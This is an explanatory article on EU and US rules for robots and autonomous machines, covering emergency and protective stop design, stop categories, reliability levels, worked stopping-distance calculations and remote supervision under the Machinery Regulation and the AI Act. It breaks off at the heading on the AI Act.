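# Human override, secure updates and safety cases for robots and autonomous machines

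## The three requirements and the rules that contain them

Robots and other autonomous machines do physical work without a person steering each movement. They weld car bodies, move pallets, harvest crops and help surgeons operate. They can also crush, cut or run over people, so governments regulate how companies build, sell and use them. Three requirements recur in these rules. Human override means that a person can stop the machine or take it over. Secure update means that only authorised and traceable updates can change its software. Some sectors also require a safety case, a structured document in which the maker argues why the machine is safe.

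### What each requirement is for

An override is any means by which a person can stop a machine, take control of it or cancel its decision. Examples include a red button on the casing and a screen from which a supervisor can send a vehicle back to its dock. Regulators want overrides because automatic safeguards sometimes fail in ways that a person on the spot sees at once. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to brake by hand. Nobody watches a driverless machine as closely as that driver, who is already at the controls and looking ahead, so regulators treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

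A secure update is a software change that the machine checks before installing it. It checks the file's origin (it came from the maker), integrity (nobody altered it on the way), version (it is right for this model and newer than the installed one) and authorisation (someone entitled to approve it did so). These checks are needed partly because an approval describes a machine as it stood on a certain day, and a new file can make it a different machine overnight. A faulty update can also reach every vehicle of a model within hours, while a worn brake endangers the people around one vehicle. The file may also come from an attacker. Under the new European machinery rules, the misuse that a maker has to foresee will include malicious acts by third parties, according to a law firm's summary, Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

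A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator or maker must look for hazards that rule-writers did not foresee and explain what it did about them. EU machinery law does not require a safety case by name. Its nearest equivalent is the technical documentation, which the maker must keep for at least ten years and which may include source code that authorities can request. Much of the content is the same, but a complete set of test reports can still lack an argument for why the tests support the claim of safety.

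### An example robot, and two ways for it to learn

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates these requirements. It weighs 300 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its brakes engage 0.2 s after its sensors detect something, and then slow it at 2.5 m/s². At top speed it has about 340 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as a 35 kg load that has fallen one metre. The fleet has 500 of these robots. Two of the robot's components use machine learning: a person detector, which decides whether something in the sensor data is a human being, and a route planner, which chooses its path through the aisles.

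Engineers create a learned component by running a training procedure over a large set of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The procedure adjusts the component's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Safety depends heavily on when the parameters stop changing.

A frozen model stops changing before release. The maker trains version 1 of the person detector, tests it and installs it on all 500 robots. It may then collect recordings from the fleet, train version 2 in its own laboratory, test that, and send it out as an update. Because each version stays fixed, test results from Monday still apply on Friday to every robot that runs the same version. A frozen detector can still be unreliable, for example by missing a person who is crouching in a way that the training examples never showed.

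Continued learning means that the machine itself changes a model's parameters or rules while in use. Suppose each robot's route planner adjusts to the traffic in its own aisles. After a month the fleet may contain 500 different planners, none of which the maker has tested. The robots never received an update file to check, and any safety case describes a planner that no longer exists. A robot that marks an aisle as blocked on its map will drive differently afterwards, but its planner still counts as frozen because the robot has changed only its data, not its parameters. A fleet's planner also counts as frozen if the robots send recordings to the maker for retraining, however often the maker releases a new version.

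### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

Machinery law mostly specifies required results, not methods. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists "essential health and safety requirements". One of them obliges makers to ensure that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Engineers must work out which ports, protocols and checks would satisfy it.

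Technical standards set out how to meet the law's requirements. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to draft them, as it did for the new law in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). When the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, machines built to it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A maker may prove compliance in another way, but that usually costs more and leaves more room for dispute.

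Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a machine meets the requirements. For most machines, the maker does this alone, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists riskier categories. For those in Part A, the maker must always use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. For those in Part B, the maker may assess the machine itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover everything relevant. Otherwise it must also use a notified body, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. The maker of a Part B machine may therefore need a notified body because a harmonised standard is missing.

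Part A has two new entries for machine learning that ensures a safety function and shows "self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation does not define. Gowling WLG interprets the entries as covering any machine learning in a safety function, which would include the example robot's person detector even if the maker freezes it.

### Who regulates which machine

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce machinery law for factory and warehouse robots. National approval authorities approve road vehicles, type by type, under a separate 2018 regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies civil aircraft designs. A ship is regulated by the state whose flag it flies, which applies conventions agreed at the International Maritime Organization. Medical robots fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices, and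 national authorities supervise the market.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets most of these borders through exclusions. It excludes motor vehicles, seagoing vessels and, to the extent that aviation law covers the same requirements, aeronautical products. Some machines are only partly covered. For example, the regulation applies to a crane mounted on a lorry but not to the lorry itself. Where a more specific EU law covers some of a product's risks, that law replaces the Machinery Regulation for those risks only.

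### The change of January 2027

As of early October 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new robots in the EU. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Some documents give the originally printed date of 14 January, but a later correction moved it by six days, according to a table of changes from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software. Machines already on the market by 20 January may stay there under the old rules. For example, a customer who takes delivery of 300 robots before that day and 200 after it would run one fleet under two laws.

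IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes industry's campaign to postpone parts of the Regulation. Makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment asked the Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on connected products, applies in full. They also wanted the machine-learning provisions delayed until at least 24 months after official guidance was complete. By March 2026 they had dropped the machine-learning request without giving a reason and were arguing mainly from cost, which they estimated at more than one million euros per platform architecture and up to five million for certain makers. ETUC opposed any delay, arguing that the hazards of remote access were not new and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more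 time.

The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015*, adopted on 4 September 2026, again gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Directive ends. The date is therefore unchanged for all provisions, including those on cybersecurity and machine learning.

The makers had a better case on standards. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool industry, complained that the relevant standards would arrive too late to use, and the timetable since then has partly borne this out. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to publish EN 50742, the standard on protection against corruption, in October 2026, about three months before the requirement applies, and the Commission must still cite it after that. The first list of harmonised standards under the Regulation has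 also been delayed. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by the construction-equipment makers, gave the third quarter of 2026 as its expected date, but a later article by IBF Solutions gives only "before the end of the year".

The September decision cites the 2025 editions of EN ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, under the old Directive. It also repeals that Directive's entire list of standards from 20 January 2027. Unless the new list is out by then, robot makers who follow EN ISO 10218 will lose the presumption of conformity after about four and a half months.

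### The July 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is also relevant to AI in machinery. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI safety components in products that need third-party assessment. Annex I of the Act sorts product laws into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, in addition to the product law. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products under Section B, and the sector's own legislation has to impose the high-risk requirements on the maker.

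*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Medical devices remain in Section A. The move was contentious. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that negotiations collapsed on 28 April over how the AI Act should interact with product safety law, before the parties settled on 7 May.

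Under the same regulation, the Commission must add the missing requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. The Parliament and the Council give the Commission the power to adopt these acts, and either can object to them. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, such as risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and robustness, and its duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

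ETUC believes this weakens workers' protection. It argues in Social Europe that legislators have replaced clear, directly applicable duties with rules that nobody has seen, and have left a gap until August 2028. But the legislators say in the recitals of the European Union's July regulation that applying both laws to one machine might lead to overlaps, and that the delegated acts must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, agrees in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, and adds that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

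The complaint about a gap is weaker than it sounds, because the July regulation also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products to the same date, 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the example robot's person detector would not have had to meet those rules before then. Meanwhile, some provisions on machine learning in the Machinery Regulation apply from January 2027. A gap would open if the Commission is late or if its acts leave something out.

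ETUC is more persuasive on that risk. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act to claim conformity with the Machinery Regulation. ETUC rightly objects that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The AI Act standards are also behind schedule. But the legislators bound the Commission more tightly for machinery than for aviation. Aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", while the machinery acts must ensure that those requirements "are reflected", by a fixed date. No draft of the machinery acts appears to be public yet, so no one can yet check the promise of equal protection.

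ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could let systems such as the forklift's AI braking fall outside the high-risk category. The July regulation changed the definition, which now covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, as well as components whose failure endangers people or property. Emergency braking and the example robot's person detector both seem to qualify. The route planner is harder to classify. Its maker would probably describe it as performance optimisation, which the recitals exclude from safety functions, but it might still qualify because a malfunction that sends 300 kg down a crowded aisle would endanger people.

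### The United States

American federal law has no counterpart to this system for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. Its inspectors enforce general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The detailed requirements are in an industry standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, and no federal law requires makers to follow it.

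European standards are voluntary too, but a maker who sells the example robot in the EU must first show that it meets the legal requirements, whether or not the maker uses a standard to do so. A maker who sells it in the United States has no such federal duty, and the legal burden falls first on the employer who puts the robot to work. The standard still has some force there, because buyers can require it in their contracts and OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

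## Designing a stop function that works

A stop function includes everything needed to make a machine safe in response to a sign of danger: a sensor or button, the logic that reads its signal, and the brakes or switches that carry out the stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects someone's legs in the robot's path. Robots also need a normal stop, for switching off at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added the normal stop as a safety function, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for that purpose.

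### Which hazards need a stop, and what counts as safe

A designer should try to remove a hazard before adding a stop for it. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says machine makers should first build the machine so that the hazard cannot arise, then add protective measures for the hazards that remain. A lower top speed, for instance, reduces the harm from every collision, including those the sensors miss.

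The designer needs to decide what a stop would achieve for each hazard. Suppose the example robot carries shelves on a deck that it can raise and lower. A stop helps if the robot is about to hit someone in an aisle or trap a foot under the deck, but a hard stop may make it shed its load. Stopping does not put out a battery fire, and a burning robot that has stopped in front of an emergency exit is worse than one that has driven past it.

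The next decision is the safe state, the condition that the machine must reach. For the example robot, this means standing still with the brakes on, the motors without power and the deck held at its current height. The deck needs its own brake or lock because, under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a power interruption must not cause any moving part, or anything the machine is holding, to fall. A stopped machine must also not drift in a way that presents a risk, so the wheel brakes have to hold 300 kg plus the load on the steepest ramp in the warehouse.

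Removing all power does not always make a machine safe. A robot arm that lifts steel plates with an electromagnet drops the plate when the current fails. Its designer can fit a gripper that holds without power, or keep the magnet's circuit live. The Regulation allows a circuit like this to stay live when someone isolates the machine from its energy sources, if the maker takes special steps to protect operators.

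A motionless robot may also be pinning someone to a wall. The contents list of CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of ISO 10218-1, includes a clause on moving the robot without drive power and another on what the instruction handbook must say about it. The example robot needs a way to be moved without power too, such as a lever that releases the brakes so that two colleagues can roll it back.

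### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the controls cut power to the motors immediately. In category 1, they bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut the power. In category 2, they stop it the same way but leave the power on. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, adds in *Stop Categories* that its category 2 stop keeps the arm on its planned path.

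Category 0 is the simplest because it depends only on the switch that removes the power. But a machine without power may keep moving. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users of its drives to keep everyone out of the zone of operation while an axis coasts down. Many machines therefore have brakes that are held open by electricity and closed by springs when the power is cut.

Such brakes may grip too hard for the load. A box 0.4 m deep that stands unsecured on the deck starts to tip at 2.5 m/s² if its centre of gravity is more than about 0.8 m above the deck. At 5 m/s², that height falls to about 0.4 m. Category 1 suits the example robot better, because the controller can hold the deceleration to 2.5 m/s² for the 0.6 s it takes to stop from full speed, and only then remove the power.

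The disadvantage of category 1 is that the controlled braking can fail. Schneider Electric notes that this phase is not safety-relevant in its category 1 stop. The safety-relevant part is the removal of power at the end, which a timer can trigger whether or not the machine has slowed. Suppose the example robot's timer is set to 0.7 s and the controlled braking never begins. The robot travels 1.05 m at full speed before the timer cuts the power. If its spring brakes then slow it at 2.5 m/s², it travels another 0.45 m. The total is 1.5 m instead of 0.45 m, and the designer should check that the safety distance allows for this.

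An emergency stop can be category 0 or 1. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* gives those two options for both emergency and protective stops. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, states that category 2 may not be used to shut down a machine when there is danger. Category 2 is useful for pauses in which a machine must hold its position, such as when an arm waits for the next part. EU law calls this an operational stop and requires the controls to monitor and maintain the standstill, because a powered motor can start moving again.

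### What EU law requires of the emergency stop

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires one or more emergency stop devices on machinery. People must be able to see and reach them quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. If the machine works with others, such as a conveyor that feeds it, the stop must also be able to halt those machines if their continued operation may be dangerous.

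The emergency stop must work at all times, in every operating mode. A technician who switches the example robot to maintenance mode may disable some of its sensors, but never the emergency stop button.

The law makes an exception for portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures that the risk calls for. A machine with a heavy flywheel that takes as long to run down after an emergency stop as after a normal one might qualify.

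The Regulation accepts the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards because it depends on someone pressing a button in time. Most of the time nobody is within reach of the button. Even when a worker is, if they take 1.5 s to notice that the example robot is heading for a colleague and press the button, the robot travels 2.25 m before its controls receive the command.

For mobile machines, section 3.3.3 of the same annex states that section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function. The emergency stop rules therefore cover the example robot's lifting deck but not its driving. For driving, other rules require the robot to be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely under every load, speed and gradient that its maker allows. It must also work in a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.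 A maker would still be unwise to fit a button that stops only the deck, because anyone who presses it will expect the whole robot to stop.

### How reliable the stop must be

Parts wear out and circuits fail, so the designer has to decide how often the stop function may fail. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, defines five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning one that leaves the stop unable to work. The ranges below are from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The last column applies them to the example fleet, assuming its 500 robots each run 6,000 hours a year, or three million hours in total.

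| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30 to 300 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 9 to 30 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 3 to 9 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 0.3 to 3 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 0.03 to 0.3 |

A failed stop function injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before anyone, or any self-test, detects the failure. Still, a failure rate that seems negligible for one robot can mean several failed stops a year in a large fleet.

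According to DGUV, three questions determine the level a function needs. Could the injury be irreversible, such as death or the loss of a limb? Are people in the danger zone often or for long, for example more than once every 15 minutes? Could they still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly? The example robot can crush someone against a shelf, and pickers share its aisles all day. The function therefore needs level d if pickers can usually step aside, or level e if the aisle is too narrow for that. The designer could also widen the aisle or lower the robot's speed, which may cost less than a better control system.

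The chosen level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. Suppose the scanner has a dangerous failure rate of 0.2 per million hours, the logic 0.1 and the brakes 0.8. Each part reaches level d, but the stop fails if any one of them fails, so the rates add up to 1.1 per million hours, which is level c. The designer can raise the level with longer-lasting parts, with self-tests that find faults early, or with two independent channels, so that a single fault does not disable the stop. Two channels help little if the same dirt, heat or short circuit can disable both. ISO 13849-1 therefore assigns points to eight measures against such common causes, and a design that relies on testing or duplication needs at least 65 points out of 100.

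The failure rates cover only random hardware failures. DGUV distinguishes these from systematic failures, which are in the design from the start and include software errors. Systematic failures are especially important for machine learning. A person detector that misses crouching people does so even when its hardware works perfectly, so calculating hardware failure rates won't reveal the problem. The standard addresses software through requirements for how engineers specify, write and test it. Those requirements are better suited to rules written by a programmer than to parameters set by training.

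### What ISO 10218 requires of industrial robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d and a fault-tolerant circuit structure for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition largely replaced this rule with a list of almost every conceivable safety function of an industrial robot application, each with a default level. IBF Solutions reports that the emergency stop is mandatory at level c, while the protective stop and a function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of 250 mm/s are mandatory at level d. A designer may depart from these defaults only after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which requires more documentation.

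The red emergency stop button can be less reliable than the scanner because it is a backup. The scanner's protective stop acts many times a day, while the button may go unused for months. A button that nobody presses can stay broken for a long time without anyone knowing, so regular tests matter a great deal. EU law requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable.

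The new edition also relaxes the requirements for Class I robots, which are very weak and pose no significant hazard. Their safety functions usually need only level b. For applications that have no fences and allow contact between robot and person, the standard limits pressure and force, and distinguishes a hand that the robot clamps from an arm that it pushes aside.

If the maker mounts an arm on the example robot, ISO 10218 applies to the arm but not to the robot's driving. CEN's text excludes mobility hazards when a robot is fixed to a driverless truck or mobile platform, and it lists the EU's extra requirements for mobile machinery as not covered. For the driving, the maker has to look to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

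### Keeping the stop independent of the driving software

The software that drives the example robot is large, changes often and includes a learned route planner. If a stop command had to pass through that software, a software crash or a bad update could block the command. Under the Machinery Regulation, faults in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once the stop command is given.

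Engineers usually meet this requirement by giving the stop its own path. In ABB's robots, according to the company's manual, a safety-rated sensor connects to a dedicated safety input on the controller. In the example robot, a laser scanner monitors a fixed zone in front of the robot and sends its signal to a small safety controller. When anything enters the zone, the safety controller starts the stop and its timer cuts the power, regardless of the planned route.

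The learned person detector can then slow the robot early, for example when it recognises a person 10 m away, so that the scanner rarely has to intervene. It must not be able to cancel the scanner's stop. The maker can improve the detector without having to prove that it catches every person, because the scanner, a much simpler device, provides the protection. Runtime monitors apply the same idea by checking a learning machine's actions against fixed limits.

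Some companies want the safety system and the driving software to work more closely together. Mint reports that the chip designer Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoid robots that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Nvidia's Amit Goel argues that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and with more context. This design is attractive because a scanner with a fixed zone cannot distinguish a person from a trailing piece of plastic wrap, and every needless stop costs money and tempts someone to disable the scanner. But each exchange between the two systems is another way for a fault in one to affect the other. A maker who chooses this design has to show that the safety system still works when the driving software sends it bad data, which is harder than proving that a separately wired scanner is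 independent.

### Wireless stops and lost connections

A supervisor's portable stop button, or a control room that can halt the whole fleet, depends on a radio link. Under section 1.2.6 of the EU annex, the interruption, return or fluctuation of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and section 1.2.1 applies the same rule to a failed or faulty wireless connection. The law also requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

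To make a wireless stop fail safely, the designer has the button unit continuously transmit a short coded message that gives the robot permission to move. The robot stops when the messages cease, whether someone has pressed the button, dropped the unit into water or jammed the radio. A button that transmitted only when pressed would fail if a flat battery or a gap in radio coverage kept the message from getting through. An attacker can still use jamming to halt the fleet, which is a nuisance, but cannot use it to keep a robot running.

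The designer must choose how long the robot waits before it treats a lost signal as a stop command. At full speed, the example robot may travel 0.75 m before it begins to brake if the limit is 0.5 s, and 3 m if the limit is 2 s. A very short limit causes false stops whenever a metal shelf briefly blocks the signal. If one access point serves the entire warehouse, its failure stops all 500 robots, some of them perhaps across an escape route. The law requires that the loss of the network not create a hazard, but it does not require the machine to stop. A robot that can detect people by itself might reasonably finish crossing the escape route before it stops.

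A stop function works only if the robot's safety does not depend on the network. EU law requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person is giving orders through remote supervision.

### Working out the distance

A protective stop is useful only if it begins early enough. The method for robots that keep their distance from people, known as speed and separation monitoring, adds up how far the person and the robot each move before the robot is stationary. It was developed for robot arms, but the arithmetic is the same for a vehicle. For the example robot at full speed, with a person walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance is:

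1.6 × (0.2 + 0.6) + 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 1.28 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 2.03 m

The first term is the 1.28 m that the person covers in the 0.8 s the robot takes to stop, which consists of 0.2 s to react and 0.6 s to brake (1.5 m/s divided by 2.5 m/s²). The second is the 0.30 m that the robot travels at full speed before its brakes engage. The third is its braking distance of 0.45 m, which is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The person's movement accounts for well over half of the total, so counting only the robot's stopping distance of 0.75 m would give a dangerously low result.

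The result still needs allowances because an outstretched hand may arrive well before the body that the sensor has detected, and the sensor misjudges positions slightly. Adding 0.85 m for reach and 0.10 m for measurement error, both illustrative values, increases the distance to 2.98 m. A real design should take its walking speed and allowances from the current edition of EN ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. According to the European Commission's September decision, the standards bodies have revised the 2010 edition, so older worked examples may be out of date.

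The braking figures also need to come from measurements. ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and makers of mobile robots have at least as much reason to measure, because a heavy load, a worn brake or a wet floor lengthens the stop. If deceleration falls from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 2.03 to 2.97 m, again excluding allowances.

Reducing the robot's speed is the designer's most useful way to shorten the distance it needs. At half its top speed, 0.75 m/s, it needs 1.06 m instead of 2.03 m. If shelves hide people until they are 1 m from the robot's path, the formula permits a speed of just under 0.7 m/s, even without allowances, so the robot must slow down before every such corner. The formula assumes that people walk. If someone runs at 3 m/s towards the robot while it is moving at top speed, it needs 3.15 m. A maker who expects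 running, for example near a loading bay at the end of a shift, should plan for that distance.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Everything so far assumes that a machine without power stays upright and harmless. Engineers call such machines statically stable. A humanoid robot is dynamically stable, which means it stays on its feet only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International chairs an expert group on humanoids. In t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, he explains that the traditional red button does not really work for them, because a humanoid that loses power will probably fall over. The fall could be more dangerous than letting the robot walk on.

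The article describes Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, as 1.80 m tall and 65 kg in weight. If it falls and its centre of gravity drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 510 joules, roughly 50% more than the example robot's kinetic energy at full speed. At a trade fair, a Digit that had been moving boxes for some time suddenly collapsed onto the concrete floor and dropped what it was holding. Some newer humanoids weigh close to 90 kg, according to Mint. Their makers told Mint that they know of no one who has been seriously injured or killed by a humanoid, but few humanoids work near people yet, so this record offers little reassurance.

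Makers have proposed several alternatives. Agility's Pras Velagapudi wants the robot to have time to reach a safe state. It could slow down when someone comes too close, put down its load and go to its hands and knees before it switches off. This resembles a category 1 stop with a more elaborate first phase. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as an unresponsive knee joint, and that if it fails, it collapses onto itself. The Californian company Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting the robot's upper body on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of gravity low.

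The wheeled base is the easiest to defend because its geometry keeps it stable without power. The other two depend on parts whose failure may be the reason for the stop. Kneeling requires working joints, a working computer and some battery charge. A controlled collapse must work from any posture, including when the robot is halfway up a step and holding a box at chest height. The makers' accounts include no test results on how often these manoeuvres succeed, how long they take or how much room they need. Until such results exist, the dependable measure is to keep people away, as at one car-parts factory where Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

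An ISO working group is writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for these machines. It will cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall when its power fails, including four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that publication was planned for about May 2028. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the group, says in t3n that it wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. This is sensible while nobody knows which method is best, but the standard will need a demanding test that every method has to pass.

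The Machinery Regulation will apply to humanoids about 16 months before that date. Its wording leaves room for the makers' proposals, because an emergency stop must avoid creating additional risks and must, where necessary, trigger "safeguard movements", which could include kneeling. It is less certain whether the rule covers a humanoid's walking, because the emergency stop section does not apply to travelling.

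The problem is clearer with a multirotor drone, which has no stable position in the air without power. If its motors are cut at a height of 30 m, it hits the ground about 2.5 s later at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A 2 kg drone then carries almost 600 joules. The usual alternatives are to hover, land on the spot, fly back to a chosen point or open a parachute. Hovering only postpones the decision until the battery runs low. Landing on the spot is safe if nobody is underneath, which the drone may be unable to detect, and flying back requires a reliable position and a clear route. A parachute still works after a total loss of power, but it needs height to open and then drifts with the wind. Cutting the motors makes sense close to the ground, or when a fall would do less harm than letting the drone continue on its course.

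A driverless car stays upright without power, but other traffic keeps moving. A driver approaching from behind at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 m to stop. A car that halts in its lane just beyond a bend may leave the driver less distance than that. Developers therefore design a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the car warns other drivers and moves to the hard shoulder or another place out of traffic.

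But pulling over requires steering and a view of the surroundings, and a fault in either may be what made the stop necessary. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice after a collision, because someone may be lying under the car, where its sensors may have no view. In that case the car should stay where it is, even in a traffic lane. The car's software therefore has to recognise what has just happened to choose correctly, whereas the example robot's scanner only has to detect that something is in the way.

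## Giving a person the means to take over

When a machine stops, someone has to decide whether it should start again, move aside or stay where it is. For a warehouse robot, this may be an operator beside it, who can see and touch it, or a supervisor who looks after a whole fleet from a desk and sees only what the cameras show. In a car that drives itself on the motorway, it is the driver, who may have been watching a film and may have to take the wheel while the car is still moving. The law gives each of these people different powers.

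### The operator beside the machine

The operator has the widest powers. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, people must be able to see and identify the controls easily and use them "without hesitation or loss of time". The maker must place the controls outside the danger zone, except for those needed inside it, such as an emergency stop or the handheld unit a technician uses to teach a robot arm its movements.

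Many machines have more than one control position. The example robot might have a panel on its casing and a screen at the supervisor's desk. While someone is using one position, the law requires the controls at all the others to be locked out, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Only one person at a time can therefore make the robot move, though anyone can stop it. Without this rule, a supervisor could restart the robot while a technician had an arm under its deck.

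Before starting a machine, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone. If the operator cannot do this, the controls must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to get away or prevent the start.

Maintenance sometimes requires a technician to run a machine with a guard open or a sensor switched off. The operating mode for this work must disable all other modes and allow dangerous movements only while the technician holds down a control. It must also reduce the risk, for example by limiting the machine to a very low speed, and ensure that triggering a sensor cannot start a dangerous movement. A technician who locks the example robot in this mode can raise the deck a few centimetres at a time, and the supervisor cannot move it from the desk. If a design cannot meet all these conditions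 at once, the maker must make the work area safe another way.

An operator can prevent a wrong movement only if they recognise it in time. The Regulation therefore requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to have the machine communicate its planned actions in a way operators understand. The example robot could project its next turn onto the floor, so a picker can see that it is about to enter an aisle where someone is on a ladder.

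### The supervisor of a fleet

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance of an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor uses a device to receive information and alerts and to give the machine limited orders. The machine must have this function "where relevant", so the maker has to judge whether its machine needs it.

The supervisor may only order the robot to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may not raise its speed or tell it to ignore its scanner. Because the robot performs its own safety functions, the scanner must still keep the robot from moving if the supervisor presses start while a picker is kneeling in front of the robot.

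The function must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when the protective devices are working. The supervisor must also receive complete and accurate information about the robot's operation and position, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires action. A single forward-facing camera on the example robot would probably not be enough, because it would not show the space behind the robot or a person's foot under the deck.

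These conditions also apply to the stop order. Read literally, the wording forbids a supervisor whose video has failed from stopping the robot remotely, just when they would most want to. The legislators probably meant to prevent people from starting or moving a machine they cannot see. The maker can avoid the problem by having the robot stop on its own when the supervisor loses the picture or a protective device fails. The supervisor then does not need to send a stop order, and nobody can start the robot until the fault is gone.

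The Regulation also requires that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active, but it does not define "active". The word could mean that the radio link and the desk software are running, or that a person has logged in. Since the surveillance is non-permanent, the requirement cannot mean that someone must watch the screen all the time. But an alert is useless if nobody is there to see it, so a cautious maker would require a supervisor to be logged in and to confirm their presence from time to time.

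Either reading is hard to reconcile with letting a robot that has lost its connection finish crossing an escape route before it stops, but the maker could argue that clearing the route is part of reaching a safe state.

A supervisor can also become a driver. Legally, a machine's driver is anyone responsible for its movement, including someone who guides it by remote control. If the supervisor uses a joystick to steer a stuck robot around a pallet, the rules on remote control probably apply. Those rules require the control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls and affect no other, and the robot to stop automatically if the driver loses control. Sending the robot to a preset parking bay looks like supervision, but drawing a new path on a map for the robot to follow is harder to classify.

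### What the AI Act adds

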